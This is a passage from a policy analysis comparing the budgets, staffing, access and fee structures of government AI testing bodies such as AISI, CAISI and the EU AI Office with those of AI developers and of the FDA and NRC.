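A larger budget alone doesn't make testing deeper if testers can't access the model. IFP reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still lacked access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. Lack of time can limit testing just as much. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while one AISI elicitation experiment took two weeks.

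Legal powers can partly make up for a small budget. According to Lawfare, the EU AI Office can also demand a model's source code when it evaluates the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, which would be about $390 million on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, nearly five times AISI's annual budget. A developer would probably take that threat seriously even if the office's safety unit had only 40 people.

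However, forcing a developer to open its model is only useful if someone can test it. Lawfare describes the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own small team. According to FedScoop, Kratsios told Congress that CAISI needs resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Even with a bigger budget, building an experienced team may take a year or more.

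Money spent before testing starts makes a short testing period more productive. Apollo ran one simulated task 10,000 times in its three days of testing, which would have been impossible without automation. A body with finished tests, computing already paid for and several experts available can learn much more in three days than one that has to build its tests after the model arrives.

Testing bodies can do more with the same budget if they share tests. If three bodies each spent 300 staff-days a year maintaining tests in each of six risk areas, they would spend 5,400 staff-days in total. Sharing one set would save 3,600 of those, about a year's work for 16 people. Some of this cooperation has begun. Lawfare describes an international network that is developing common evaluation methods and standards for documenting results, with members including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan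 and South Korea.

A mistake in a shared test affects every body that uses it, though. If all three bodies use a hacking exercise with a faulty target, their agreement proves little. They also can't share a test if one government classifies its content, and each may need to do its own elicitation on models the others don't have. Sharing is likely to save the most on the software that runs tests and the least on the most sensitive biological and nuclear questions.

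### Must governments match developers?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts without redoing all its bookkeeping, and a testing body could check a developer's evaluations in the same way. Suppose 10% of a developer's test results contain a serious error. Rechecking 30 random results would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of these errors, whether the developer ran 300 tests or 30,000. The testing body's workload would depend far more on how rare an error it wanted to catch than on how much the developer had spent.

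Auditing would be less effective if errors were rare or the developer had never run the important test. If only 1% of results were wrong, checking 30 would find an error 26% of the time. No sample of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra would have included AISI's simulation of attacks on outside software projects, because OpenAI had run a different test. A government body therefore needs enough staff to design some tests from scratch, and access to the developer's records for the tests it only wants to check.

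IFP's staffing estimate already assumes that CAISI and companies will divide the work of testing. It gives CAISI few people for testing models' general abilities because companies do that well, though IFP still wants CAISI to repeat and review some of those tests. IFP sees much more room for extra staff in finding backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, and in testing how well models resist attack. IFP regards both as open research problems.

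Governments can also contribute knowledge that companies can't hire. Nuclear weapons designers and intelligence analysts can judge whether a model reveals secrets, or compare its abilities with what a hostile government is trying to do. A few weeks of their time might add more than several million dollars of automated testing. The spending ratio therefore leaves out one of the government's main advantages.

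Those specialists mostly work elsewhere in government and have other duties. CAISI still needs its own staff to turn their knowledge into a test and run it on each new model. Classified knowledge is much less helpful for testing whether a model deceives its users or could speed up AI research. Developers have more experience in those areas than most governments.

A fixed budget may still not be enough. A developer tests its own models, while a government also has to consider those of the developer's competitors and open-weight models from abroad. Suppose the number of models rises by half, the cost of testing each one doubles, and AISI's budget grows from £60 million to £100 million. Costs would triple while the budget rose by two-thirds, so AISI could test each model at only 56% of the earlier depth. It would need £180 million to maintain that depth, even without trying to match any developer's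 research spending.

### Drug and nuclear regulators

Some American regulators are far larger than the AI testing bodies, and companies pay for much of their work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a fiscal 2026 budget of $7.069 billion, including $3.641 billion from fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requested $971.5 million and 2,792 full-time equivalents for the same year in its *Congressional Budget Justification*.

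| Body | Annual budget | From fees | Fee share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, all programmes, fiscal 2026 | $7,069 million | $3,641 million | 52% |
| FDA, human drugs, fiscal 2026 | $2,498 million | $1,813 million | 73% |
| NRC, fiscal 2026 (requested) | $971 million | $819 million | 84% |
| AISI, 2026-27 (planned) | $80.5 million | None | 0% |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $15 million | None | 0% |

The NRC's budget is about $348,000 per full-time equivalent, almost exactly what IFP assumed for each CAISI employee before adding allowances for overhead, contracts and computing. The size of the NRC's budget therefore mostly reflects its number of staff. The NRC requested less for fiscal 2027, at $892.3 million and 2,606 full-time equivalents, but even with that cut it would have roughly 80 times CAISI's estimated staff.

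Companies pay the FDA and the NRC for decisions they need, since they generally can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval or run a reactor without the NRC's licence. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, have no power to approve models. The EU AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its permission for each release.

The FDA also shows why a powerful regulator doesn't need to match the resources of the companies it oversees. Drug companies pay for the clinical trials, and FDA staff examine the results. This works partly because both sides follow established rules about what a trial must measure. AI developers also do most of their own testing, but no comparable rules cover how to elicit a model's capabilities, how many attempts to make, or what evidence a developer needs before release. A small AI testing body therefore has to develop methods while it checks results.

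The NRC's staff numbers are also a poor guide to AI testing because reactors change slowly. NRC staff can build up knowledge of a plant over decades, whereas AISI may have a few weeks with a model that its developer replaces within months. But inspecting a reactor requires people on site, while software can test several copies of a model at once.

The NRC's funding system is easier to copy. By law, the agency must recover nearly all of its budget through fees, except for certain excluded activities. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports an expected total of $819.7 million for 2026, with $189.4 million from charges for specific services and $630.3 million from annual fees. A testing body funded mainly by annual fees would be less tempted to please whichever company was about to order an evaluation.

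Frontier developers could easily afford such fees. If five companies split the cost of IFP's $84 million centre equally, each would pay $16.8 million. For Anthropic, that is about 0.05% of annual revenue at the first-half rate. A flat fee could still seriously burden a small company, so lawmakers might prefer to base fees on revenue or the computing used in training.

If CAISI charged fees, Congress would have to decide whether they added to its public funding or replaced it. The law on prescription drug fees sets conditions meant to keep the fees from replacing appropriations. From 2021 to 2026, the FDA's fee income grew by 32%, while its appropriations grew by 4%. National Law Review called fees' share of the FDA's 2026 funding a historic high and linked the debate to concern about industry influence. At the NRC, fees mostly replace public money, leaving taxpayers to cover about $152 million.

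An AI testing body could be more vulnerable to that influence because so few companies would fund it. If one of five equal payers left the market or challenged its fee in court, a fifth of the income would be at risk. The body would also need public money to test Chinese open-weight models, unless American developers agreed to pay for tests of their competitors. All of CAISI's published evaluations are of Chinese models, so such tests could be a large part of its work.

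Donations would be a weaker substitute for appropriations. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI. The money could help pay for fellowships or joint projects, but a company that disliked a test result could stop giving. IFP still wants appropriations to pay for the centre's core work.

### Which ratio to use

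The largest ratios are useful for deciding whether more public testing is affordable. The cost of IFP's $84 million centre would equal about 0.25% of Anthropic's operating costs at the first-half rate, so developers' accounts offer little support for the argument that society can't afford it, whether taxpayers or companies pay.

Pay ratios are a better guide than total budgets to whether a government can recruit. AISI's top salary is roughly half what many new PhDs earn at AI companies. A testing body could have a generous total budget and still lose the people who know how to use it.

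The best measure of how much independent scrutiny a developer faces would be the ratio of government evaluators testing its models to the developer's own evaluators. Suppose 50 of AISI's technical staff test models and divide their time equally between five developers, so that each developer gets the equivalent of ten people. If OpenAI had 50 to 100 evaluators, the ratio would be between 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Comparing AISI's 100 technical staff with OpenAI's 200 safety staff gives 1 to 2, which makes government testing look much stronger. Developers could settle the question by publishing the size of their evaluation teams.

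Testing depth can be estimated without a figure for developer spending, because the limits on staff time and model access would be the same if Anthropic's research budget were half as large. In the earlier staff-day example, 11 testers have about 20 staff-days for each risk area of each model, before subtracting any time spent building tests. With three days of access, they might not be able to use all of those staff-days, and with a month, they might run out of staff time before access ends.
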